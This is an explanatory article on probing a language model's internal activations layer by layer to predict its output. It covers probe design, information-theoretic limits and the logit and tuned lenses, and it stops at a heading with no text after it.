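# Predicting a language model's output from its internal activations, and what each layer reveals

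## What is predicted, from which activations, and with what kind of network

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model computes these probabilities through dozens of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a second, much smaller network that takes some of these activations as input and learns to predict something about the model, such as which answer it will give to a question. If a probe predicts the answer well from the activations of a middle layer, then the answer was in some sense already present at that layer, before the later layers had run and before the model had produced a word. Researchers repeat this at every layer and plot how well the probe predicts, and many of them take the layer where the curve climbs as the place where the model forms its decision.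 How far the curve supports that interpretation depends a good deal on what the probe had to predict, which activations it received, and how much a network of its kind can work out for itself.

### One pass through a transformer

The language models in this field are nearly all transformers, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, is a convenient size to think about. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The model cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each, the token's embedding. From then on every token position has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector in two steps, both of them additions. In a simplified version of the formulas that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based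 Language Models*, layer *l* does this at position *i*:

*mid* = *x*(*l*−1) + Attention(positions 1 to *i*, as they stood after layer *l*−1)

*x*(*l*) = *mid* + FeedForward(*mid*)

The vector *x*(*l*) is the hidden state at that position after that layer. The running sum that the layers add to is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the original embedding plus the output of all previous layers, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it.

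The feed-forward step works on one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. At position *i*, an attention step assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, multiplies their vectors from the previous layer by a learned matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the residual stream at *i*. Information therefore never moves from later positions to earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can use only the current token and so can at best learn patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Only the last position of a prompt can draw on the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, so researchers usually take activations from there.

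After layer 32, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If "B" has a logit of 3 and "A" has a logit of 2, and we ignore all other tokens, B has a probability of 0.73 and A has a probability of 0.27. Greedy decoding always picks B, while sampling draws a token at random using these probabilities, so it picks A in about a quarter of runs. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of B to 0.88, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.62. *DiffSampling* (2025) explains that a temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding. The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and begins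 the next pass.

### The basic experiment

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) illustrates the method with a question about whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit bone (option A) or resorb it (option B). The prompt ends with "Explanation:" so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought). Llama 3.1 8B writes two sentences about cells that break down bone and then answers B. Ashok and May ask whether that answer could have been predicted at the colon, before the model wrote its explanation.

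To find out, a researcher can run the model on many such questions, say 1,000. For each one, they store the hidden state at the colon after every layer, let the model finish, and record its final letter. This gives 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers per question, or about 131 million numbers in total. They then pick a layer and train a probe on 700 of the questions, using the stored vector as input and the model's letter as the label. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, adds a constant, and predicts B if the result is positive. Training adjusts the probe's weights but not the language model's. The researcher tests the probe on the other 300 questions, then trains and tests a new one on the next layer.

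Testing on unseen questions matters more here than in most of statistics, because a linear probe of this size has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 700 examples to fit. It can match almost any set of labels, even labels from a coin flip, so a perfect score on the training questions is no evidence that the probe has found a real pattern. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this by reducing each vector from 2,048 numbers to 16 before it reaches the probe, using only the training questions to work out the reduction. Choosing the layer needs the same care, because picking the best of 32 layers by score depends partly on luck. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) therefore set aside 10,000 trivia questions for finding the best layer and kept them out of the final evaluation.

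A linear probe has no hidden layer, while a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) has at least one. On Llama's vectors, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, and an MLP with 512 hidden units would have over two million. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a method that needs hardly any training. They average the hidden states of questions the model got right, average those of questions it got wrong, and score each new question by its position along the line between the two averages. Simple probes appeal to researchers because they have little capacity to solve the task by themselves, but Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that some authors recommend the most complex probe available as the best gauge of what a layer contains.

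The way a probe produces its prediction can decide the result. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, add three-digit numbers. They then tried to predict the first digit of its answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. Their linear probe produced a single number, which they rounded to the nearest digit, and it did badly at every layer. Another probe, also without a hidden layer, had a separate set of weights for each of the ten digits and chose the digit with the highest score. It reached about 92% accuracy in the last few layers. The likely reason is that rounding only works if the digits lie in order along a line, and Sun and colleagues found them arranged more like a circle. A probe may therefore score poorly even when the hidden state contains the information.

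### Origins in image recognition

Belinkov traces the idea to two studies of 2015, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The layer-by-layer version comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked with networks that recognize images. At each layer *k* they took the activations *h* and trained

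*f*(*h*) = softmax(*W* *h* + *b*)

to predict what the image showed. They likened the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once, and took care that no signal from the probes flowed back into the network. They also recommended storing the activations first: their machine could push about 100 images a second through the network but read stored activations at 6,000 a second, which makes it cheap to go over the same data many times.

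Alain and Bengio's main result concerns ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and whose blocks, like those of a transformer, add their output to a running sum. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of held-out images. The error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth, 57% after the twelfth, and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at every block except one, where it rose by one percentage point. They found this regularity surprising because training directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. They also cautioned that later layers can't hold more information about the image than earlier ones. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use.

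The same paper also tested probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. The probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer. Random layers can rearrange the input in a way that helps a probe, so higher probe accuracy at later layers need not reflect anything the network has learned.

The probes' labels were the true classes of the images. If ResNet-50 mistook a wolf for a husky, the probe still had to answer "wolf" to be correct. The curve therefore shows where the correct class becomes readable, which is close to where the network's own prediction becomes readable only to the extent that the network is right. This difference is crucial for predicting what a model will say. Alain and Bengio note that probes can also be fitted to other labels.

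### The model's output, the right answer, and whether they match

In the osteoclast example, the model outputs B, which is the correct answer. If its explanation had gone wrong and led it to output A, the correct answer would still be B and the model would be wrong. A researcher can train a probe on the same stored vectors to predict the model's output, the correct answer, or whether the two match, and papers do not always distinguish these labels.

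When a model answers most questions correctly, it is hard to tell whether a probe predicts the model's output or the correct answer. If the model gets 95% of a test set right, a probe that has learned only the correct answers will also match the model's output 95% of the time, and its score won't show whether it would have caught the other 5%. Because only the model's mistakes can separate the two, Sun and colleagues used 800 additions, half of which the model got wrong. A probe that followed the model's output perfectly would score just 50% against the true sums. They trained one probe to predict the model's digit and another to predict the true digit, and both got above 90% in the deeper layers. Their test set had only 240 additions, so a gap of two or three points between probes may well be noise, but it is hard to doubt that the hidden states carried both digits, even where the model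 got the sum wrong.

A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model will be correct. For a trivia question, this label indicates whether to trust the model's answer, but not what the answer will be. A linear probe may be able to read off both the model's answer and the correct one, but it cannot compute from them whether the two match, because matching is a form of the exclusive-or problem, whose cases no straight line can separate. Sun and colleagues' error detectors either compared the predictions of two probes or used nonlinear probes, and most scored above 90%. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted correctness with a purely linear probe, which must have been picking up something else, perhaps closer to confidence, since its score also tracked how often models replied that they did not know.

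The format of the question also matters for this label. Ashok and May report that their probes fail to predict whether the model will get a multiple-choice question wrong, and attribute this to knowledge the model lacks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can pick the right option by chance. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, and no probe can predict which guesses will be right. This may explain part of the disagreement.

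### Measuring success

When the target is the model's own output, the natural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the probe's prediction matches that output. If the probe predicts the model's letter on 261 of the 300 test questions, agreement is 87%. Ashok and May call this measure "consistency" and report 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Agreement should be compared with a baseline, because if the model answers B on 70% of the questions, a probe that always predicts B already agrees 70% of the time. Random sampling can also limit agreement. If a model samples its answer and gives B with probability 0.73, any probe will be wrong at least 27% of the time on that prompt, which is why many studies set the temperature to zero. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) instead predicts how consistent the answer would be across repeated runs.

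For yes-or-no labels such as correctness, most authors prefer AUROC, also written AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose the probe assigns scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two questions the model got right, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two it got wrong. The probe orders three of the four possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and a probe can't raise it by always guessing the more common label. If a model is right 90% of the time, a probe that always predicts "right" has 90% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

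*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass its tests from the activations at the last token of the programming task. Prompt length alone gives 0.657. Prompt length is a crude text-only baseline, a predictor that uses the model's input text but none of its activations. A better baseline that used what the prompt asks for might come closer to 0.881.

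KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first probability. If the model's final probabilities for A and B are 0.1 and 0.9 and an early layer suggests 0.5 and 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the two distributions are identical, it is 0. The measure suits methods that turn an intermediate hidden state into a full next-token distribution, such as the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the tuned lens as learning an affine map to apply before the unembedding.

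### Depth and time

Each hidden state comes from a particular layer and token position, so "early" can mean early in the network or early in the text. For example, layer 3 at the colon before the explanation is early in both senses. Layer 32, the last layer, is early only in the text at that token, because the model has yet to write any of the explanation. To compare layers across models of different sizes, researchers often use relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Ashok and May's main probes use layer 18 of 32, a relative depth of 0.56.

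Which layer predicts a token best can depend on how far ahead that token lies. In Sun and colleagues' study, the predicted digit comes right after the equals sign where the activations are read, so the last layer must encode it, and accuracy does peak in the last four or five of 26 layers. In Ashok and May's study, the token after the colon is "Osteoclasts", so the last layer must encode that word but need not encode the letter B. A late peak in the first study and a middle layer in the second would therefore not contradict each other, and any comparison of layer numbers between studies should take into account how far ahead the predicted token lies. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) varies both layer and distance, with a separate probe for each combination, trained to predict the token the model itself generates at that distance.

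Ashok and May also varied the layer and the token position separately. Probes on early layers did poorly on every dataset, while whether middle or late layers did best depended on the dataset. To test token position, they trained probes on every token of the question. On CosmoQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, probes on the first quarter of the tokens agreed with the model's eventual answer at close to the chance rate. Agreement then rose slowly, with a considerable jump at the final tokens. The probes' confidence was nevertheless slightly higher on the early tokens.

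## What a layer can and cannot hold about the output

In the sense Claude Shannon defined in 1948, every layer carries the same amount of information about the output, and so does the prompt. Probes still predict the output more accurately from some layers than from others, so their accuracy must measure something other than the amount of information.

### All positions of a layer

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. If an outcome *Y* takes the value *y* with probability *p*(*y*), its entropy is

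*H*(*Y*) = − Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fair choice between A and B has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that falls on B 70% of the time has 0.88 bits. The mutual information between *Y* and some data *X* is the average amount by which knowing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

The data-processing inequality concerns anything computed from *X* alone, written *t*(*X*):

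*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Each transformer layer computes its hidden states only from those of the previous layer. This computation can't add information about a label from outside the model, such as the correct answer to a question, so the total information about that label across all positions can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next.

Information about the model's own next token can't fall from one layer to the next. In a 32-layer model, the states of layer 10 determine layers 11 to 32 and therefore the logits, and under greedy decoding the logits determine the token. With the layer-10 states and a copy of the model, one can run the remaining layers and get the token exactly. The same holds for layer 1. If the model samples instead, every layer still determines the probabilities, and the only uncertainty left at any layer is the random draw.

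In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues examined what probing can reveal about BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions. They probed for labels such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one can in principle recover the sentence from its states, so the states hold exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does. Looking for extra syntax in them therefore makes no sense. They suggested that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead, but did not attempt to define it.

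Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far a probe can fall short of the theoretical quantity. BERT's state for a word must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as the word's fastText vector, which is the same in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best one. In six of eleven languages, the probes on BERT still did worse than those on fastText, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this result to the limited training data.

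### The last position

Attention keeps adding information from earlier positions to the vector at the last position, the usual input to a probe, so the inequality does not constrain that vector in the same way. In Ashok and May's prompts, the last token is always a colon, whose embedding is the same for every question. Before layer 1 the vector therefore holds 0 bits about the answer, and anything a probe finds in it later must have come through attention. A rising curve at the last token can show when that information arrives.

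Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how the information in a token's state changes from layer to layer. They trained the same architecture as a language model, as a translation model and as a masked language model, which learns to restore words that have been hidden or replaced. In the language model, a token's state held less information about the input token at its position as depth increased, and more about the next token. In the masked model, information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues note that a layer as a whole cannot regain information about the input that an earlier layer lost, and conclude that the token regained it from its neighbors. Their estimate was coarse because they sorted the states into 10,000 clusters and kept only the cluster numbers. Part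 of the change they measured may therefore reflect how well the clusters captured the information, rather than how much of it the states held.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that arrival explains most of a rising curve. It proves that two different prompts almost surely give different states at the last position. The distance between the two states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, so a single setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by pointing an attention head at the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore miss the zero set with probability one, and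 gradient descent cannot move them onto it.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart at the middle layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

If the colon's state already identifies the prompt after layer 1, it holds everything that the prompt reveals about the answer, and a curve that climbs from layer 1 to layer 20 can't show that the state gains information in Shannon's sense. But a probe trained on 700 questions can make little use of differences as small as a thousandth. Even the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to recover prompts needs the states at every position. With those, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. *Recovering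 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty of recovering a prompt to the computation required, since only one input matches the states. Over the middle layers, the last token probably receives information in a form that a simple probe can use.

Predicting tokens further ahead is more complicated because every new position in Llama's explanation starts at layer 1. In each layer, attention reads the output of the layer below at earlier positions, which the model caches to avoid recomputing it. The letter B, two sentences after the colon, therefore depends on cached states from the bottom of the network up to layer 31. No later position reads the colon's state after layer 32, which is used only to choose the next token.

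The argument that any one layer determines the output therefore covers only the next token. For the letter B, the states of layer 20 don't directly supply the lower-layer states that later positions will read. One can still argue that they identify the prompt, which determines everything else, but inferring the answer that way is much less direct than reading it off layer 20. A probe for a later token may well do best below the last layer, even though the model still has all the information it needs.

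### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the example of an intercepted coded message. It contains as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Real observers can't, so for them decryption creates information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also lists the rule that processing cannot add information as one of the apparent paradoxes that arise from assuming observers with unlimited computing power.

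Xu and colleagues limit the observer to a family *V* of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor *f* receives either *x* or nothing (∅) and returns a probability for every *y*. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family,

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of E[ −log₂ *f*\[*X*\](*Y*) ]

(strictly an infimum, since a family may only approach its best value), and the usable information is the reduction that *X* brings:

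*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. Suppose a model answers B on 70% of questions. Without access to the activations, the best a predictor can do is assign B a 70% probability every time, which gives an average surprise of 0.88 bits. If the best linear probe on layer 18 lowers that average to 0.35 bits, the layer holds 0.53 bits of linearly usable information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that ordinary probing already estimates this quantity, since most probes are trained to minimize average surprise.

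A small example shows how it can rise while Shannon's information stays put. Let *a* and *b* be two independent features of a prompt, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model answer *y* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. At some layer the hidden state contains just *a* and *b*. A logistic probe, which is a linear probe that outputs a probability, computes

P(*y* = 1) = σ(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*)

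where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Start with all three weights at zero, so that the probe gives every case a probability of one half. Raising *w*₁ helps with the case (1, 0) but hurts as much with (1, 1), and small changes to the other weights cancel in the same way. The loss is convex in the weights, so a point that no small change improves is the best point overall. The average surprise stays at 1 bit, just as it would with no input, and the probe extracts 0 bits even though *a* and *b* determine *y* completely.

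Now let the next layer compute *a* AND *b* and add it to the hidden state.

| *a* | *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* + *b* − 2(*a* AND *b*) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum in the fourth column always equals *y*. A logistic probe that multiplies this sum by 20 and subtracts 10 assigns 99.995% to the right answer in all four cases. Larger weights bring the surprise arbitrarily close to zero, so the probe now extracts 1 bit. Shannon's information was 1 bit at both layers, and an MLP would extract 1 bit from both because it can compute *a* AND *b* itself.

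A linear probe would therefore show the answer appearing at the second layer, while an MLP probe would show a flat line. Both results would be correct, because each curve measures how readable the answer is to one kind of probe. The metric also matters. At the first layer, a classifier that predicts 1 whenever *a* or *b* is 1 gets three of the four cases right, even though the usable information there is zero.

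The example also explains much of the disagreement over how complex a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, which is right for estimating Shannon information. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family *V* as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and a large family is a weak hypothesis. A probe that can solve the task by itself scores high at every layer, a problem that control tasks are designed to detect.

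Even with a fixed family of probes, a falling curve can make the loss of information from context look larger than it is. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older network with two layers that take context into account. The first layer gave the probe 0.20 bits more than plain word vectors did, and the second gave it 0.16 more. When they gave the probe the word vector alongside the hidden state, so that the state only had to supply what the word alone did not, the values became 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline had come from the word itself becoming harder to read from the hidden state. The same correction changed the part-of-speech curve for RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, but not its curves for named entities and sentiment.

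Usable information is defined by the best predictor in a family, and a researcher needs enough examples to get close to that predictor. The error bound that Xu and colleagues derive typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) includes the amount of data in the measure itself, which suits the small training sets common in this field.

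Layers can also make information less usable. In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) applied the model's own unembedding to every layer of Llama 3 and Phi-3 models and measured how much a passage raised the log-probability of the words in a question about it. The amount rose and fell several times with depth, and its sum over the layers was often negative, for example −6.8 for a question about the name of a fish in a children's story. Usable information as Xu and colleagues define it can't be negative, because a predictor can always ignore its input. Kim and colleagues used a single fixed readout that wasn't trained on the middle layers, so a dip in their curves may only mean that the unembedding is a poor readout for that layer.

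### The ceiling set by sampling

Random sampling limits how accurately a probe at any layer can predict the model's output, because the draw depends on a random number generated outside the network. If a model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, a probe can match its sampled answers at most 80% of the time, by always predicting A. A probe that instead sampled A and B with the same probabilities as the model would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is also how often two runs of the model agree.

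Over a whole test set, the ceiling is the average probability of the most likely answer to each question. If the model is certain on half of the questions and split 80–20 on the other half, the ceiling is 90%. Agreement of 88% would then be close to the best possible, whereas at temperature zero it would leave 12% of the answers unexplained. An 80–20 draw has 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If A and B are equally common overall and every question is split 80–20 one way or the other, a probe can extract at most 0.28 bits about the sampled answer from any layer.

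With a chain of thought, the ceiling on a probe's accuracy depends on the probability of each final letter, averaged over all the explanations the model might write. A model can be nearly certain of its letter after writing an explanation and still be split 80–20 at the colon, before it writes one, because different explanations lead to different letters. The ceiling at the colon is then 80%, and on average it rises as the model writes. At temperature zero, the ceiling is 100% from the start because the prompt determines the entire text. If a probe scores lower in that case, it is because the answer is hard to read from the activations it gets.

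### A peak before the last layers

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, report a result that at first seems to conflict with this theory. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state at the last position and the next token in four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate rises through the early layers, peaks before the last few, and then falls. They interpret the peak as the point where the model represents a task in its most general form, before the final layers shift to memorized patterns.

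Chang and colleagues give their most detailed figures for GPT-2 Small on an artificial task. Each sequence has items such as "S3_N77", in which the S numbers advance by a constant step and wrap around at 13, while the N numbers are noise. The fine-tuned model has to predict the next S number. Half of the test uses sequences that wrap around at other values between 5 and 25. They measured accuracy at each layer by stopping the model there and taking its answer.

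| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, wrap at 13 | Accuracy, other wraps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0185 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.1883 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.2721 | 55.2% | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.2475 | 65.9% | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.0188 | 71.6% | 93.2% | 50.0% |

The mutual information estimates for layers 6 and 12 are almost the same, although the answer taken from layer 6 is never right and the one from layer 12 is right 72% of the time. The estimate for layer 12, 0.0188, must be too low. By Fano's inequality, picking the right one of 13 equally common numbers 93% of the time requires at least 3.1 of the possible 3.7 bits, which is more than a hundred times the estimate. Including the harder sequences lowers this minimum, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

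The method of estimation probably explains the discrepancy. Chang and colleagues take 100 examples at a time, scale every hidden state to length 1, and compute a similarity exp(−*d*²/2) for each pair, where *d* is the distance between the two vectors. They do the same with the embeddings of the true next tokens. Each 100-by-100 table of similarities, rescaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, has an entropy

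*S*(*K*) = −tr(*K* log *K*)

which is high if the vectors point in many directions and near zero if they all point the same way. With *Z* for the hidden states and *Y* for the token embeddings, the estimate is

*S*(*K*_Z) + *S*(*K*_Y) − *S*(*K*_Z ∘ *K*_Y)

where ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, again followed by rescaling.

This estimate depends on how far apart the vectors are, while mutual information depends only on whether they can be told apart. Suppose two answers are equally common, their embeddings are at right angles, and the hidden state points in one direction for the first answer and another for the second. The true mutual information is 1 bit for any two distinct directions, and a linear probe can recover the answer perfectly. The estimator gives 0.89 bits if the directions are opposite, but only 0.04 bits if they are 8 degrees apart. A last layer whose states all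 point in nearly the same direction would therefore score close to zero however well the unembedding separated them, which is the most likely explanation for the collapse at layer 12.

Similar complaints about kernel estimators predate the paper. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) reports the criticism that their results change under linear transformations and with layer size, and cites a correlation between such estimates and the variance of hidden layers. *Information flows of diverse autoencoders* (2021) identifies kernel width and input scale as crucial to the result. Chang and colleagues got curves of the same shape with two other kernels, but those kernels also use distances or angles between vectors of length 1, so switching to them does little to avoid this problem.

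A real peak in mutual information before the last layer would not violate the data-processing inequality either. The estimates use the state at a single position, which can gain or lose information from layer to layer, and the target is the true next token, which comes from the text rather than the model. If the target were the model's own next token, the actual mutual information could not peak before the last layer, because the last state at that position produces the logits and no earlier state there can hold more information about the token drawn from them.

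Evidence beyond the estimator also suggests that the final layers are specialized. Between layers 10 and 12, accuracy rises by 40 points on the familiar sequences and falls by 7 on the unfamiliar ones. Chang and colleagues also gave each layer's contribution an adjustable multiplier and trained only these multipliers. In a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on commonsense questions, training the multipliers on questions about family relations reduced the weight of the final layers. Accuracy on the family questions rose from 0% to 21%, while accuracy on the commonsense questions fell from 95% to 68%. This fits other findings that middle layers often work better than the last one for outside tasks. It is less relevant to where the model's own output becomes readable, since an answer taken from layer 12 of GPT-2 Small, its last layer, always matches that output by construction.

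## Decoding the next token from every layer

The logit lens treats the hidden state of an earlier layer as if it came from the last one. It normalizes the vector, which brings it to a standard scale, and then applies the unembedding matrix and the softmax. With *W* for the unembedding matrix and *x*(*l*) for the state after layer *l*,

LogitLens(*x*(*l*)) = softmax(*W* Norm(*x*(*l*)))

Decoding the next token from each layer doesn't require training a probe. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the method to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who found in 2020 that the distributions decoded from GPT-2's successive layers move fairly steadily toward the final one.

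### Why the logit lens fails at some layers

The final state is the state after layer *l* plus everything the later layers add, so the model's actual output is

softmax(*W* Norm(*x*(*l*) + *F*(*l*+1) + … + *F*(*L*)))

where *F*(*k*) is the contribution of layer *k* and *L* is the last layer. The logit lens leaves these contributions out. That is reasonable if later layers mostly make small corrections to a prediction that is already there, and Belrose and colleagues found some support for this view in Pythia 6.9B, a 32-layer model from the research group EleutherAI. At every layer, the contribution pointed at least slightly in a direction that reduces the model's error in 95% or more of cases. Removing any single layer except the first barely worsened the model's predictions, which fits with later layer-skipping experiments by Csordás and colleagues.

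The logit lens works badly in some other models. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, another EleutherAI model with 32 layers, it gives no sensible predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and Meta's OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read, which is rarely a plausible next token.

The logit lens also gives some tokens systematically higher probabilities than the final layer does. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many positions in a text and compared the averages with those of the final layer. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same divergence between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B is only 0.0068 bits, even though the models differ greatly in size. With a bias this large, part of any change from layer to layer is predictable before the model has seen the text,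 so one can't treat the sequence of predictions as a belief that responds to evidence.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, if the later layers add roughly the same vector for every text, the unembedding gives distorted results without that vector, even though it carries no information about the text. Second, layers arrange information differently. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions with extremely large values appear at layer 4 and dominate the states from there on. Even without those two, the correlations between dimensions gradually change with depth. An intermediate state can therefore contain usable information about the answer that the unembedding doesn't decode.

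### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer:

TunedLens(*x*(*l*)) = softmax(*W* Norm(*A*(*l*) *x*(*l*) + *b*(*l*)))

The vector *b* stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, and *A* translates from the arrangement used at layer *l* to the one used at the end. Training leaves the model and its unembedding unchanged and adjusts *A* and *b* to minimize

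E[ KL(*p*(final) ‖ *p*(lens)) ]

which is the average KL divergence of the lens's distribution from the model's final one. The target is thus the model's own output and not the token that actually came next in the text. Belrose and colleagues argue that this gives the lens no incentive to learn more than the model has learned.

For Llama 3.1 8B, *A* and *b* would together contain about 16.8 million numbers per layer, which is large for a probe. A separate unembedding for each layer, similar to Alain and Bengio's image probes, would need about 525 million. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps on about 262,000 tokens per step, or about 66 million in total. Training a full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. At about the same time, Din and colleagues proposed a similar method that used linear transformations to bypass a transformer's later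 layers.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on six families of models released between 2019 and 2023: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX. The largest model has 20 billion parameters. They measured error by perplexity, where a value of 10 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and its perplexity tended to fall with each layer. It was also much less biased. A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with a modest increase in error, and one trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA 13B.

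A lens can have low error while relying on features the model doesn't use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden state and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model.

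A second test in Pythia 160M replaced the values along the ten most important directions at one position with values from another text, to see whether the lens's and the model's outputs shifted the same way. The shifts matched more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results are good for later layers but less helpful for early ones, where the shifts matched least and a direction can matter to both the lens and the model without being a prediction of the next token.

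With a lens for every layer, prediction depth can be defined as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues computed it for Pythia 12B on eleven multiple-choice tasks and compared it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to each question. Questions that took longer to learn also tended to take more layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, recognizing duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens, so a poor readout can reverse a conclusion about depth, at least in this model.

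A prediction from an early layer can also be more accurate than the final one. When the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, lens predictions for three models were most accurate at an early layer, and their accuracy fell to chance by the last layer.

### Common words first

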